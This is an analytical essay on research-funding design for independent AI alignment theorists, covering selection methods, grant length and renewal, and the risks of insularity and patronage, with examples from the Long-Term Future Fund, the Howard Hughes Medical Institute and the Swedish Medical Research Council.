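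Drawing lots among candidates who pass a threshold takes a minute, while a committee can spend days on borderline cases, as the Future Fund's staff did. Favouritism also can't affect the draw, although it can still affect who passes the threshold. This method has a disadvantage for conceptual work, because a candidate with one passionate supporter and four puzzled readers may never reach the draw.

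Trials of partial lotteries can show whether researchers accept the idea and whether different people apply. To learn whether a lottery selects better research, a funder would have to choose some grantees by lot and others by ranking from the same group of applicants, then compare their work years later. Goldstein and Kearney note that funders are reluctant to experiment with their procedures and have mostly based reforms on intuition. For now, the case for lotteries rests mainly on their low cost and on how little anyone seems to learn from the final ranking.

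### How the Long-Term Future Fund decided

The Long-Term Future Fund averages its managers' scores, but one manager takes the lead on each application. In 2023 it assigned each application to a manager, who investigated it and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold had varied between 2.0 and 2.5, and rose to 2.9 as money became scarcer.

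A higher threshold especially disadvantages candidates who divide opinion. If the investigating manager gives the mathematician +5 and a colleague gives her 0, her average of 2.5 would have met most of the old thresholds but not the new one. If no colleague adds a score, the investigator effectively decides alone.

The managers mostly didn't calculate a grant's value explicitly, and one guessed that they did so for 5 to 20% of grants. Another usually compared a proposal with a typical grant that was only just worth making. If the proposal cost three times as much, he asked whether he would rather have it or three of the typical grants. This comparison is quick and accounts for cost, but it depends on his remembering the typical grant accurately.

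Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe how one manager, Oliver Habryka, combined weak signals when he recommended $100,000 for the theorist Vanessa Kosoy, half of her pay for two years. He had engaged little with her main research agenda and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply. He relied on positive references and on comments she had made in other discussions, which seemed to him to show a deep understanding of alignment. He admitted he was deferring to other people so much that he didn't trust his own predictions about the work.

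Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year's research by Alexander Turner, although he disagreed with Turner's choice of direction. Turner had produced more interesting results than Habryka thought that direction could yield. Habryka's praise is good evidence of Turner's ability because prior sympathy for the approach can't explain it. Averaging scores for the project might have hidden this evidence, so evaluators should score the person and the plan separately.

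The fund accepted a much larger share of applicants than the top tenth in the earlier example. Bergal and colleagues report that it made 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023 and accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50.0% without those it rejected at first sight. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, reports 263 grants from 878 applications (30%) between March 2022 and March 2023. The periods differ, and the 37.4% rate probably leaves out applications that people withdrew or that the fund passed to others. In 2020 the fund made 34 grants from 211 applications (16%).

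These rates cover everything from conference travel to a year's salary, so they aren't a good estimate of the mathematician's chance of getting three years' pay. They do show that the fund couldn't have raised the quality of its grantees much by being selective. If it had taken the best-scoring 37%, the selection intensity would have been about 1.0, and scores with a validity of 0.2 would have raised average quality by only 0.2 standard deviations over choosing at random.

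The rates also depended on how much money the fund had. Bergal and colleagues estimate that the threshold they adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants they made earlier that year. In mid-2023 they also put on hold about 40% of the grants above the new threshold. A proposal that failed then might have been funded a year earlier, so other funders can't take a rejection as strong evidence against the applicant.

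### A rule for a small funder

A funder with five evaluators and money for ten people could combine these methods. The evaluators would score everyone separately before any discussion, to keep their opinions as independent as possible. The funder would give seven of the ten places to the candidates with the highest averages, leaving out anyone below a minimum standard set in advance.

The funder would keep two places for candidates whom the average had excluded but an evaluator wanted to champion. Each evaluator could propose one such candidate a year, with written reasons and an estimate of the candidate's chance of success. The other evaluators could block the choice only for dishonesty, a conflict of interest or a specific error that the champion couldn't answer. If more than two proposals survived, the funder would draw lots between them. The last place would go by lottery to someone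 just below the top seven.

The seven-two-one split is a guess. A funder whose evaluators all share one view of the field should probably reserve more places for champions' picks and choose some champions from outside. The mathematician's best chance would be one of the two reserved places. To get it, she needs one evaluator who understands her question well enough to explain to the other four why a definition of a goal is worth $240,000.

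## Setting the length, size and renewal of support

A funder that has chosen a candidate must decide how long to pay her, how much, and what she must do to have the funding renewed. The mathematician asked for three years to work out what it means for a system to have a goal. If the funder offers her six months, she may refuse because she would have to give up a job, or accept and pick a smaller question she can answer in that time.

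For *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed professors at the 150 US universities with the most research funding and offered each an imaginary grant of random size and length. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. A realistic change of 15 to 30% in a grant's terms moved the share of professors choosing any given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that the terms matter more for who seeks a grant than for what people do once they have it.

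The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last a year longer. An independent theorist would probably give up more, because a professor still has a salary when a grant ends, whereas the mathematician's grant is her salary. Myers and Tham's model also predicts that people care more about a grant's length if they need little equipment, have few other sources of money and dislike risk. But the result about tenure suggests that a longer grant may not make someone without a secure job any bolder.

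Professors offered larger grants were more inclined to expand their existing projects, and those offered smaller ones were more inclined to try something different. A theorist mainly needs time, so a sensible grant pays for a proper salary, some travel and the use of good AI systems. Some funders would give much more to people they already trust. When readers asked the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) how they would spend a billion dollars, one suggested giving at least $10 million each to the 20 people doing the best work, so that they could hire a staff.

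### Why early success is the wrong thing to reward

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives the main theoretical argument for patience. In each of the model's two periods, the researcher can use a known method, try a new one or shirk, and the funder sees only whether she succeeded.

Suppose the known method works 50% of the time. The new one has a 45% chance at first, but if it works once, the chance that it works again is 70%. Using the known method twice gives 1.0 successes on average. Trying the new one, then keeping it if it works and going back if it doesn't, gives

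0.45 + (0.45 × 0.70) + (0.55 × 0.50) = 1.04

The funder therefore wants her to try the new method, although it will probably fail the first time. Manso works out how to pay her so that she does:

1. The funder pays nothing for an early success on its own. The known method is more likely to produce one, so a reward would push her towards it.
2. It pays for success in the second period, including success after an early failure. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.
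3. If the new method is a real long shot, the funder may even pay for an early failure, because failing is good evidence that she tried it. It still has to reward later success, or she could shirk and collect the money.
4. The funder commits to all of this at the start. A series of short contracts costs more, and sometimes no such series can get her to try the new method at all.

In the model, threatening to end a researcher's funding after an early failure discourages shirking but also makes the known method more attractive. Someone who has left a good career to work on a question that few people reward is probably more tempted by safe work than by idleness, so in her case the threat is likely to do more harm than good.

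The model has some experimental support. Ederer and Manso report in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental* that people in a laboratory task innovated more when the pay scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than under fixed wages or ordinary performance pay. But the model assumes that the funder can recognise success when it comes. A three-year grant for conceptual work tolerates early failure automatically, but someone must still judge whether the work has succeeded before the funder can reward it. The closest thing to a reward that most funders can offer is another grant.

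### The Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of his effort on it anyway, and shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting work in 2007. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi later said that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had strong data in time.

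*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a study of whether more forgiving funding terms produce more such work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research, usually appointed its investigators for five years and normally renewed them at least once. It chose people rather than projects, gave them detailed feedback, and kept paying for two years after it decided to drop someone. A typical NIH grant lasted three years and paid for a specified project, and the NIH was much less forgiving at renewal.

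The study compares 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who relied mostly on the NIH for funding. Azoulay and his co-authors removed people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records most resembled the investigators' and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

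By this measure, appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the 1% most cited by 97%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. This increase matters because a funder that had simply picked rising stars would not expect more flops from them. The investigators moved further from their earlier topics, too.

For about three years after the appointments, the two groups published at much the same rate. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so an evaluation at the end of a three-year grant would have found no benefit. The institute seems to have allowed for this delay. It dropped 15.5% of investigators at the first review, when their recent output didn't predict who would stay. At the second review it dropped 28% of the rest, and by then recent output did predict who would stay.

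A funder has good reason to doubt that it would get the same result with newcomers. The institute looked for people who had already published an important paper without their mentors. They had university posts, and the typical investigator was close to a tenure decision. That is more secure than living on a grant, but less secure than having tenure, which mattered in Myers and Tham's survey. The investigators also had larger budgets than NIH grantees and published no more per dollar. The study therefore can't show how much of the gain came from time and how much from money, freedom or feedback. The selection committee may also have spotted people who were about to try something new anyway. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to less talented scientists.

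### The case for a short first grant

Long support is expensive when the funder has chosen badly. In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) argue that an investor who promises to tolerate failure gives up the option to stop funding, and so chooses safer projects.

Suppose the first year of a project costs $100,000 and shows whether the idea is any good, and the next two years cost $200,000 in total. There is a 10% chance that the first year goes well, in which case the finished work will be worth $2.5 million. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. The expected value of the work is $250,000. A funder that can stop after a bad first year expects to spend $120,000, so it should go ahead, but it should refuse if it has to commit to all three years at the start, because it would then spend $300,000.

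Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf apply the same reasoning to company boards. A board that offers long contracts will tend to hire an experienced chief executive, while one that can easily dismiss people can try somebody young. The Howard Hughes institute fits this pattern, since it gave generous terms to proven scientists. A funder that offered only three-year grants might well end up rejecting people like the mathematician, even if it had made its grants that long to help them.

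*Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* argues that when most ventures fail completely and a few succeed enormously, investors can hardly learn what a venture is worth except by investing in stages. Conceptual research probably has a similar pattern of results, but staging is harder to use there because a theorist's first six months may reveal very little, whereas a prototype either works or doesn't.

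Staged funding also exposes her to the risk that the money runs out before the second stage. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that paying more at the start protects against such shortages, though the funder again loses the option to stop. The risk is real in this field, where in mid-2023 the Long-Term Future Fund put about 40% of the grants above its threshold on hold. A funder can largely avoid this risk by setting aside the money for the second stage when making the first grant.

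### What six months allow

In 2020 a reader asked the Long-Term Future Fund why it so rarely gave individuals a second or third grant. The reader worried that people would go back to "safe" work in universities or established organisations when their grants ran out.

One manager replied that the fund was happy to renew people who were making strong progress, and gave two examples. He didn't expect most grants to individuals to lead to renewals, because they paid for a change of career or a single project. He also said that renewals tended to face a higher standard, because the fund took chances on projects that would probably fail and didn't want to continue those that clearly had. A first grant could still help someone employers thought too risky, because it gave her work to show them. Another manager shared the reader's worry and said the fund hadn't found a great solution.

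The higher standard makes sense when failure is visible, but a theorist in the middle of a hard problem can look just like one whose project has failed. The route to a job is also less useful to someone with her own research question, because few organisations want to hire such people. The manager who gave the two examples of renewals thought doing great work independently was hard, and he wanted a strong case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some of his colleagues were more willing to fund independent research.

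Critics think short grants favour quick, visible output, and the timing of applications shows why. A six-month grant lasts 26 weeks, and Dovetail finds that newcomers to agent foundations need about six weeks to get their bearings. If the next funder takes three months to decide, a mathematician new to the field has to apply in week 13, after only seven weeks of real work. To win that grant, she would do best to spend those weeks writing up an existing idea neatly. A 12-month grant would give her 33 weeks of real work before she had to apply.

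Across a whole field, such grants would add to the drift Wentworth describes towards easier problems. Supporters of grants lasting two to five years also point out that everyone would spend less time on applications, and that people with children need to know how they will be paid next year. However, longer grants require reviewers to decide more carefully, and each mistake lasts longer.

### Four long grants or twelve trials

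Suppose each person costs $100,000 a year and the funder has $1.2 million. It could support four people for three years each, or twelve people for six months each and then two of them for another three years each.

Suppose 20% of the candidates are strong, meaning they would do valuable work with long support. The four long grants will then include 0.8 strong people on average. If 70% of strong candidates and 20% of weak ones pass the six-month trial, then of every 100 people who start, 14 strong and 16 weak people pass, so someone who passes has a 47% chance of being strong. If two pass, the long grants will include about 0.9 strong people on average.

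That is a small advantage, and it depends on the trial's accuracy:

| Strong candidates who pass | Weak candidates who pass | Chance that someone who passes is strong | Strong people in two long grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 29% | 0.6 |
| 60% | 25% | 38% | 0.75 |
| 70% | 20% | 47% | 0.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 67% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 5% | 82% | 1.6 |

With the original trial, fewer than two people would pass about one time in twelve. If more than two pass, the funder has to choose among them some other way, and the figures are based on the assumption that it chooses at random.

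Trials beat immediate long grants when the share of strong candidates who pass, divided by the share of weak ones who pass, exceeds

2 × (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − 2*b*)

Here *b* is the share of candidates who are strong before the trial. If *b* is 20%, the trial has to pass strong candidates 2.7 times as often as weak ones, and if *b* is 40%, six times as often. At 50% or more no trial is good enough, because four long grants would include at least two strong people on average, and the plan with a trial has only two places.

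So the better a funder's first selection is, the less it gains from a trial. The mathematician's chance of being strong was 56% under one set of guesses about her references and test, and 14% under a more cautious set. The funder should offer people like her three years at once if it believes the 56% figure, but start with a trial if it believes the 14% figure.

The terms can also spoil the trial. If six-month grants lead people to produce something quick, strong candidates with slow ideas will fail more often and weak ones with tidy write-ups will pass. A drop from the third row of the table to the first would make the trials worse than the four long grants. The best people may refuse to leave a job for six months' pay. If half the strong candidates don't apply and all the weak ones do, the two long grants will go to only 0.6 strong people on average.

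The calculation may understate the case for trials because it gives the trial months no value of their own. The twelve trials include 2.4 strong people on average, and some of them may do useful work in six months or find a job that keeps them in the field.

A year-long trial would show more about each candidate, but the same money would pay for only six people. Even if that trial passed 85% of strong candidates and 10% of weak ones, the funder would end up with an average of about 0.9 strong people in long grants, much the same as with the shorter trial. It would have more money left over, because about half the time fewer than two people would pass.

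Since the numbers for the two options are so close, a one-year trial seems better for theorists because it puts less pressure on them to show quick results. A funder could set aside money for the following three years at the start and decide on renewal in month nine. Someone who has already done well in a residency, where others could watch her work, has in effect had her trial and can go straight to three years.

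### Renewal without results

In a model by Maurer and Scotchmer that Carnehl and colleagues summarise, the funder gives every first-time applicant a grant and renews it only if the applicant worked on the project. This gives people who expect to have more good ideas a reason to work, because they want the next grant. The funder needs to know only whether the researcher did the work, not how valuable it was. It is much easier to find out whether a theorist did the work than whether her definition is right.

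The Howard Hughes institute's reviews are a good starting point. Investigators submitted their five most notable papers and a short plan, then defended them before eminent scientists from outside the institute. At the first review, the investigators' impression was that the panel cared more about whether they had taken on uncertain new projects than about achievements. A funder of theorists could ask for up to three pieces of writing of any kind, including an account of something that failed, and then discuss these questions for an hour:

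- What are you trying to find out now, and how did that question come out of the last one?
- Which approach did you give up, and what convinced you?
- What must any good answer explain that you didn't know about a year ago?
- Who has made the best objection to your work, and what did you change because of it?
- What would make you drop this question?

After a year the mathematician may have no definition of a goal. She would still have a good case for renewal if she could explain why every definition based only on behaviour will fail for two programs that act alike but were built for different purposes, and say what a definition would have to be based on instead. A finished paper on a definition that she can't defend would be a poor case for renewal.

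The funder should end support if she has been dishonest, has mostly stopped working on the research, or can't answer any of the questions with an example. It should also do so if she gives nearly the same answers two years running and two outside theorists, at least one of them sympathetic to her approach, can't find anything that has changed. A lack of papers, an unpopular approach or a change of topic shouldn't be enough reason.

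One bad review should normally lead to a warning and another review six months later. Carnehl and colleagues describe a result by Green and Taylor that supports this. When a project has an intermediate step that the funder can't verify, the best design has a soft first deadline and a hard second one. If support ends, six months' further pay gives the researcher time to find work and makes her less dependent on staying in one funder's favour. At $100,000 a year, this costs $50,000 per person, so it suits people on long grants better than those on short trials.

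### Long grants when AI moves quickly

A three-year grant starting at the end of 2026 will run until the end of 2029. By then, dangerous systems may have arrived too soon for the research to help, or AI may be able to do the research itself. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 make the second possibility hard to dismiss. If a model can write proofs on that scale, paying someone for three years to prove theorems about goals seems expensive.

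If there is a 25% chance each year that something makes the work pointless, work that pays off after one year has a 75% chance of still mattering, and work that pays off after three years has a 42% chance. To be equally worth funding, the three-year project has to be about 1.8 times as valuable if it still matters. That is a serious disadvantage, but a project on a question that much other work depends on could easily overcome it. If the annual chance is 50%, the three-year project has to be four times as valuable, and a funder who believes the risk is that high should probably prefer shorter projects.

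The case for continuing support depends on which parts of the work AI takes over. Somebody still has to find formal terms for the ideas that Dovetail described as "pre-mathematical" in its 2026 call for fellows. If AI can prove theorems quickly, a good definition becomes more useful, because researchers can learn its consequences in days. Most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed also expected AI to make conceptual thinkers more valuable. But they have a stake in the field, and AI may prove good at forming concepts too. For now, AI's progress on proofs is only weak evidence about its ability to form definitions, which are much harder to check.

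Cutting grants to six months wouldn't make a three-year question quicker to answer. If time is short, it also helps to have people who already understand the problem when better tools arrive, because nobody can train new people in a few weeks.

Fast AI progress is a stronger reason to avoid a fixed three-year plan than to avoid supporting a person for three years. If a new model can prove all the lemmas on the mathematician's list, a contract with milestones would still pay her to prove them, while a personal grant would let her move on the same day. At each yearly review, the funder can ask which parts of her work an AI system could now do and what she will do instead. If she can't say what she will do instead, the funder should start the six months of final pay.

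## Limiting insularity and patronage

A funder that has watched people in a residency, questioned their mentors and paid them for several years knows its grantees well. That helps it choose, but it also creates risks of insularity and patronage. Insularity mostly harms people outside the field, whom the funder never considers, while patronage harms people inside it, who could lose their income if they displease the funder.

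Insularity and patronage can occur separately. If a dozen funders all consult the same three theorists, the field will be insular, but a grantee who offends one funder can still go to another. A donor who advertises around the world but personally decides every renewal creates patronage without insularity.

### How a field narrows without anyone intending it

People recommend those they know, who tend to resemble them. An early grant then brings contacts that lead to later grants. Hoogland thinks this happened to him when backing from Manifund's regrantors helped him win money elsewhere. Funders also share advisers. Suppose the mathematician is good, but each of three funders has a 40% chance of overlooking her. If they judge independently, all three overlook her about 6% of the time. If they all rely on the same theorist's opinion, all three overlook her 40% of the time, and her three rejections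 look like three separate opinions.

Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2020), in *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*, model the first two of these effects. Each firm's retiring worker refers one person from the next generation. The firm learns how productive that person would be and decides whether to hire them. If it declines, it can hire someone at random from a pool of people who had no referral or whom other firms turned down. The model has two equally able groups and no prejudiced employers, but one group holds more of the current jobs, and people tend to refer members of their own group.

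Suppose 100 current grantees each recommend one newcomer from a pool of 100 insiders and 100 outsiders, with 20 strong people in each group. Funders support every strong person who gets a recommendation, and nobody else. If recommendations fall at random within a group, the share of the group that gets at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of recommendations per person.

| Recommendations for insiders and outsiders | Newcomers whom funders assess | Strong insiders funded | Strong outsiders funded |
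|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 79 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 80 and 20 | 73 | 11.0 | 3.6 |
| 100 and 0 | 63 | 12.6 | 0 |

Funders lose talent because a second recommendation for the same person is wasted while somebody else gets none. Going from the first row to the second cuts the number of strong outsiders by more than half, but the total number of strong people by only 7%. A funder that cares only about the total might accept that. But the example treats strong people as interchangeable, and in conceptual research an outsider may have an idea that no insider would have.

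People without recommendations also suffer because funders can't tell them apart from people who have already failed an assessment. In the second row, 20% of those whom nobody recommended are strong, compared with only 14% of everyone without a grant, because the larger group includes people funders assessed and rejected. Bolte and colleagues call this a lemons effect and suggest marking the applicants who have never been assessed. A funder could ask each applicant whether anyone has assessed her work in detail, though rejected applicants would have a reason to lie. The funder should also treat an earlier rejection as weaker evidence than it is in the model, where firms see a referred person's productivity exactly.

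In the model, firms hire more of the favoured group after assessing them and more of the other group from the pool without assessing them, so the favoured group's employees are more productive on average even though the groups are equally able. A funder in the same position that compared its own grantees could wrongly conclude that people from its network are more able.

### Measured favouritism in Sweden

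The best-known study of favouritism in research funding is Wennerås and Wold's *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), which examined the 114 people who applied for the Swedish Medical Research Council's 20 postdoctoral fellowships in 1995. The council refused to release the reviewers' scores until a court ruled that they were public documents.

Five reviewers rated each applicant's competence from 0 to 4, along with the proposal's relevance and methods. Wennerås and Wold compared the competence ratings with the applicants' publications, giving each paper impact points equal to its journal's impact factor (the average number of citations a paper there receives in a year). Applicants with a tie to a committee member received competence ratings 0.22 points higher than others of the same sex with equally strong publications. Someone without a tie needed 67 more impact points to make up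 the difference, and the average applicant had 40 in total.

The council did not let reviewers score applicants they had ties to, so the bonus must have come from the other committee members. Wennerås and Wold concluded that these supposedly neutral members gave higher scores to a colleague's associates.

Only about 14 applicants had such ties, and the confidence interval for the bonus runs from 29 to 105 impact points. Publications also miss some of what makes a researcher good, and the other members may have heard true things about these applicants that their publications don't show. But an equally good applicant whom nobody on the committee knew had no way to provide the same information.

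Women were at a similar disadvantage, equivalent to 64 impact points. A woman without connections needed 131 more points than a connected man to get the same rating, and only three of the 114 applicants had that many.

The council's board had to resign soon afterwards, and the new board had to report to the government every year on gender equality. About a decade later, a replication with newer applications found that women scored about 10% higher than comparable men, but applicants with a tie to a reviewer still received a bonus of about 15%. The bias that changed was the one the council had watched closely. Two studies can't show that the attention caused the change, but they give a funder a good reason to measure how applicants with ties to its reviewers fare, which only requires a record of those ties.

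### Scientists at court

Researchers depended on individual patrons long before grant committees existed. In 1609 Galileo was a fairly obscure lecturer in Padua. As Carnehl and colleagues recount, he offered the Doge of Venice an improved telescope and got a higher salary and tenure. Within months he discovered four moons of Jupiter, which he named the Medicean Stars after the family that ruled Tuscany. He asked Grand Duke Cosimo de' Medici for a post that would free him from teaching, and Cosimo gave him one in the summer of 1610.

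Galileo also told Cosimo that he could judge which of other men's inventions were worth paying for. In small fields, some people still take a funder's money and advise that funder about their rivals.

Cosimo needed such advice. Rulers supported scholars for both practical services and prestige, but while they could enjoy a painting without help, they usually couldn't check new mathematics. *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’* (David, 2001) argues that patrons therefore left much of the judging to other mathematicians. Scholars then needed a reputation among their peers, so they wrote to each other about their results, posed public challenges and competed in open contests. In David's view, this helped replace a tradition of secrecy with today's open science.

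Even a scholar with a reputation could lose support abruptly when the patron died or fell into disgrace. Historians disagree about how much patronage affected the science. Biagioli, in *Galileo, Courtier*, argues that Galileo's role at court shaped his questions, methods and even conclusions. Segre (2017), in *Galileo and the Medici*, thinks other historians have exaggerated the importance of patronage, because Galileo did much of his scientific work before he moved to Tuscany and because Cosimo placed no restrictions on him.

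Cosimo was an exception, however. According to Segre, patrons usually expected some conformity, and Cosimo's successors censored the followers of Galileo whom they supported. The Medici also could not protect Galileo from the Church. When the Inquisition tried him in 1633, the Grand Duke could offer him only a carriage to Rome and the help of the Tuscan embassy. Segre suggests that Galileo might have avoided the trial if he had kept working for Venice, which was stronger and more independent. So a researcher can be at risk even if her patron is generous and leaves her alone.

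### What dependence does now

A theorist with a single funder has a reason to agree with its views. If the mathematician concludes that her funder's favourite approach rests on a confused idea of goals, she may wait until her funding is renewed to publish that conclusion.

Even grantmakers can become deferential when someone else has the final say. One of the Future Fund's regrantors, who had no budget of his own, reported that staff had approved 11 of his 21 recommendations, worth 32% of the money he had asked for. Someone approached by another regrantor thought that regrantor was mainly looking for grants the staff would accept. These are only two accounts, and staff probably gave more freedom to regrantors with budgets. But the accounts show how a fund can have over 100 people searching and still make grants that mostly reflect its staff's taste.

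Application forms create a similar pressure. *Grant applications and grand narratives* is a first-hand account of applying to three funding programmes. The Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed Grants asked what impact the project would have on the world, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for the applicant's plan to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The applicant usually wanted money for something narrow, such as testing vegans for nutritional deficiencies, but felt an urge to claim far more impact, with far more certainty, than she believed in.

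The essay describes several problems. Honest but underconfident people may never apply, while people who feel no need to be truthful will write exactly what the funder wants. Projects also grow beyond a sensible size. While applying for money to review research on stimulants, the essay's author added a plan for individual drug trials that she didn't want to run, then removed it before submitting. Applicants who know the funders also have an advantage. She once got a grant for a project after saying only that it would improve how people in her community reason, but she dared to give no other justification only because she understood the judges.

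One commenter replied that applicants will exaggerate under any system, because every funder wants a lot of impact for its money, and that good funders look for careful estimates. Another thought that projects with a convincing story about changing the world are more likely to do so. The author ranked a good understanding of the problem with an ambitious goal that follows from it first, a good understanding with a modest goal second, and a poor understanding with a grand goal third. This ranking seems right for theorists. The mathematician can explain why two definitions of a goal fail, but she would be guessing at how much her work will reduce the risk from AI.

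A funder can fix much of this by changing the application form. The essay suggests asking applicants why they want to do the project and, in a separate question, how it will help humanity, and letting someone else answer the second. It also suggests asking for outcomes at, say, the 5th, 50th and 99th percentiles of luck, so that applicants can describe what they hope for without promising it. For the mathematician, the 50th percentile outcome might be a clear account of why some definitions fail. Promising to ask follow-up questions also helps, because applicants then don't feel they have to answer every objection in advance.

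Dependence also makes people keep quiet about failure. A grantee who has spent eight months on a definition that doesn't work would help her colleagues by explaining why, but she will hesitate if her only funder reads the explanation just before deciding on her renewal. An account as candid as Shimi's of Refine is easier to write for someone who doesn't plan to ask for a second round. If funders say they welcome reports of failure, grantees will judge that by what happens to the first person who writes one.

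Finally, a grantee can lose her income for reasons that have nothing to do with her research. The Future Fund had spread its decisions across many regrantors, but all its money came from the same source. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's departing team warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. People who had planned a year or more around that money all had to look for other funding at once. Those who had already received it had to worry that the bankruptcy estate might try to recover it. ARC decided to return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

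### The April 2019 grants

Critics raised many of these concerns in 2019, when the Long-Term Future Fund published its April grant recommendations. The fund recommended a total of $923,150 for 23 recipients. Twenty were individuals, many of them little known outside the effective altruism and rationalist communities. Several were to receive about $30,000 each for independent research on theoretical questions. Habryka wrote most of the explanations, which were unusually detailed and open about his doubts.

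The most disputed recommendation was $28,000 to give winners of mathematics Olympiads printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky that anyone can read online for free. Critics doubted that this was good value and thought it would look strange to outsiders. They also objected that, across the round, too many recipients seemed to come from the managers' own circles. Donors who had expected the fund to support established organisations had trouble seeing what some of the individuals would produce.

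Habryka replied that the novel had brought talented people into the field and that Olympiad winners were a promising audience. The managers justified funding individuals by arguing that larger funders could support established organisations but rarely considered small grants to individuals. The managers also had little time to investigate strangers, so it was easier to fund people they already knew or who were known to somebody they trusted.

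The point about small grants is good, since a fund that repeats what large funders do adds little. The lack of time is a real constraint, but it also leads to insularity. An unknown applicant takes longer to assess, so a busy manager turns her down without learning whether she is good. Paying for more hours to investigate strangers would help more than asking managers to be fairer.

The critics could make these objections only because the fund had published its reasons. A fund that gave the same people money without explanation would have faced fewer complaints.

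### What networks are good for

In a young field, few people can judge the work. Perhaps only twenty can tell whether a new definition of agency improves on the last one. Most of them know one another from sharing drafts, attending the same workshops and, often, working together. A funder that excludes everybody with a tie to the candidate may have to rely on people who can't follow the argument. Li's finding that reviewers close to an applicant's work are biased but also better informed suggests that excluding them all would usually be a mistake.

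Referred workers also tend to perform better, as Pallais and Sands found. In the model of Bolte and colleagues, this happens because firms learn more about people before hiring them. A network that passes on true information saves everybody time, and charlatans would find it easier to enter a field without one. The patrons David describes turned to other mathematicians partly because they feared paying for a fraud.

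This is a good reason to ask insiders what they know, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone. It also doesn't justify a funder learning far more about its friends' students than about other people's students.

### Recusal and published reasons

Recusal means an evaluator with a tie to a candidate takes no part in the decision. It prevents the most obvious abuse and reassures donors, but the Swedish study suggests it may do little to reduce a committee's goodwill towards a member's associates.

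Requiring evaluators to withdraw when they have close ties to a candidate can also leave a small field without evaluators. Suppose each of five evaluators has a close tie to 30% of the candidates, independently of the others. At least one would have to withdraw for 83% of candidates. For 16%, at least three would have to withdraw, leaving two or fewer to decide.

A better rule would let an evaluator with a tie to the candidate write an account of what he has seen of her work, but not vote. The others would score her before learning who wrote the account. This keeps his information and makes it harder for colleagues to do him a favour, although in a small group they may guess who he is. If too few evaluators remain, two funders can exchange difficult cases.

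Publishing the reasons for each grant, as Manifund does, helps limit both insularity and patronage. But writing them up takes time, and the published reasons will be somewhat less candid, because few people will describe a grantee's weaknesses where her next employer can read them. After the arguments of 2019, a manager might also prefer grants that are easy to defend in public, which would be bad for conceptual research.

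Wennerås and Wold report that reviewers in Sweden did not resign in large numbers after a court ruling let anybody read their scores, though funders sometimes argue that reviewers will resign if their opinions become public. Reviewers for a private fund might react differently. A sensible compromise is to publish the reasons for grants and any ties between the people involved, and to send rejected applicants their reasons privately.

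### Anonymous reading and outside referrers

Funders can also hide applicants' names at the first stage. CoARA, a coalition that wants to reform how institutions assess research, considers this option in its guide for funders, *Evaluating the idea only* (2026). The guide suggests that judging the proposal alone may reduce bias against early-career researchers and help riskier ideas. The main drawback is that assessors can't easily tell whether the applicant could carry out the work. A milder option is to direct reviewers' attention to the idea, as the Dutch research council NWO did by changing the order of its assessment form.

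CoARA recommends this for project grants. It works less well when the funder is choosing a person, because the mathematician's history matters and her three-year plan will probably change. The funder can still hide her name from the people who read her writing sample or work test, then look at her history separately.

In a small field, anonymity fails most often for well-known people. Readers may recognise a theorist's ideas and be inclined to favour her, while a stranger remains anonymous. Hiding names can also hurt applicants who deserve allowances, such as those from countries with few research opportunities, because readers may not know to make them.

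A referrer from outside the field, such as a professor of dynamical systems, can say whether the mathematician's technical work is sound and has little stake in which school of alignment wins. But he may dismiss a good question because it doesn't look like mathematics to him, much as several of Open Philanthropy's reviewers were unimpressed by MIRI, so the funder should ask him only about the reasoning. His $500 fee for half a day is small compared with a grant of $240,000, but finding suitable people and explaining the task will take staff several hours, so using outside referrers makes sense only for finalists.

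### Places for people nobody knows

The most direct way to limit insularity is to reserve part of the budget for researchers the funder doesn't know. The referral model gives another reason to do this. In the model, current employees refer future ones, so a policy that raises employment in the disadvantaged group also gets more of its next generation referred, and some of the effect lasts after the policy ends. Similarly, a grant to a researcher the funder doesn't know can bring in her former colleagues and students, but only if the funder asks her for names.

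The benefit of reserving places may fade. In the model, employment becomes balanced in the long run only if referrals are balanced too. If newcomers quickly learn to recommend the same people as everyone else, funders will have to keep reserving places.

A reserve sometimes pays for weaker research. It can also stigmatize the people it funds, so a public list of grants shouldn't mark which ones came from the reserve. Funders could also easily evade the rule by funding a friend of a friend whom none of them has met. Drawing lots for a few of the places would prevent that, although a lottery discards information.

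### Several funders and a way out

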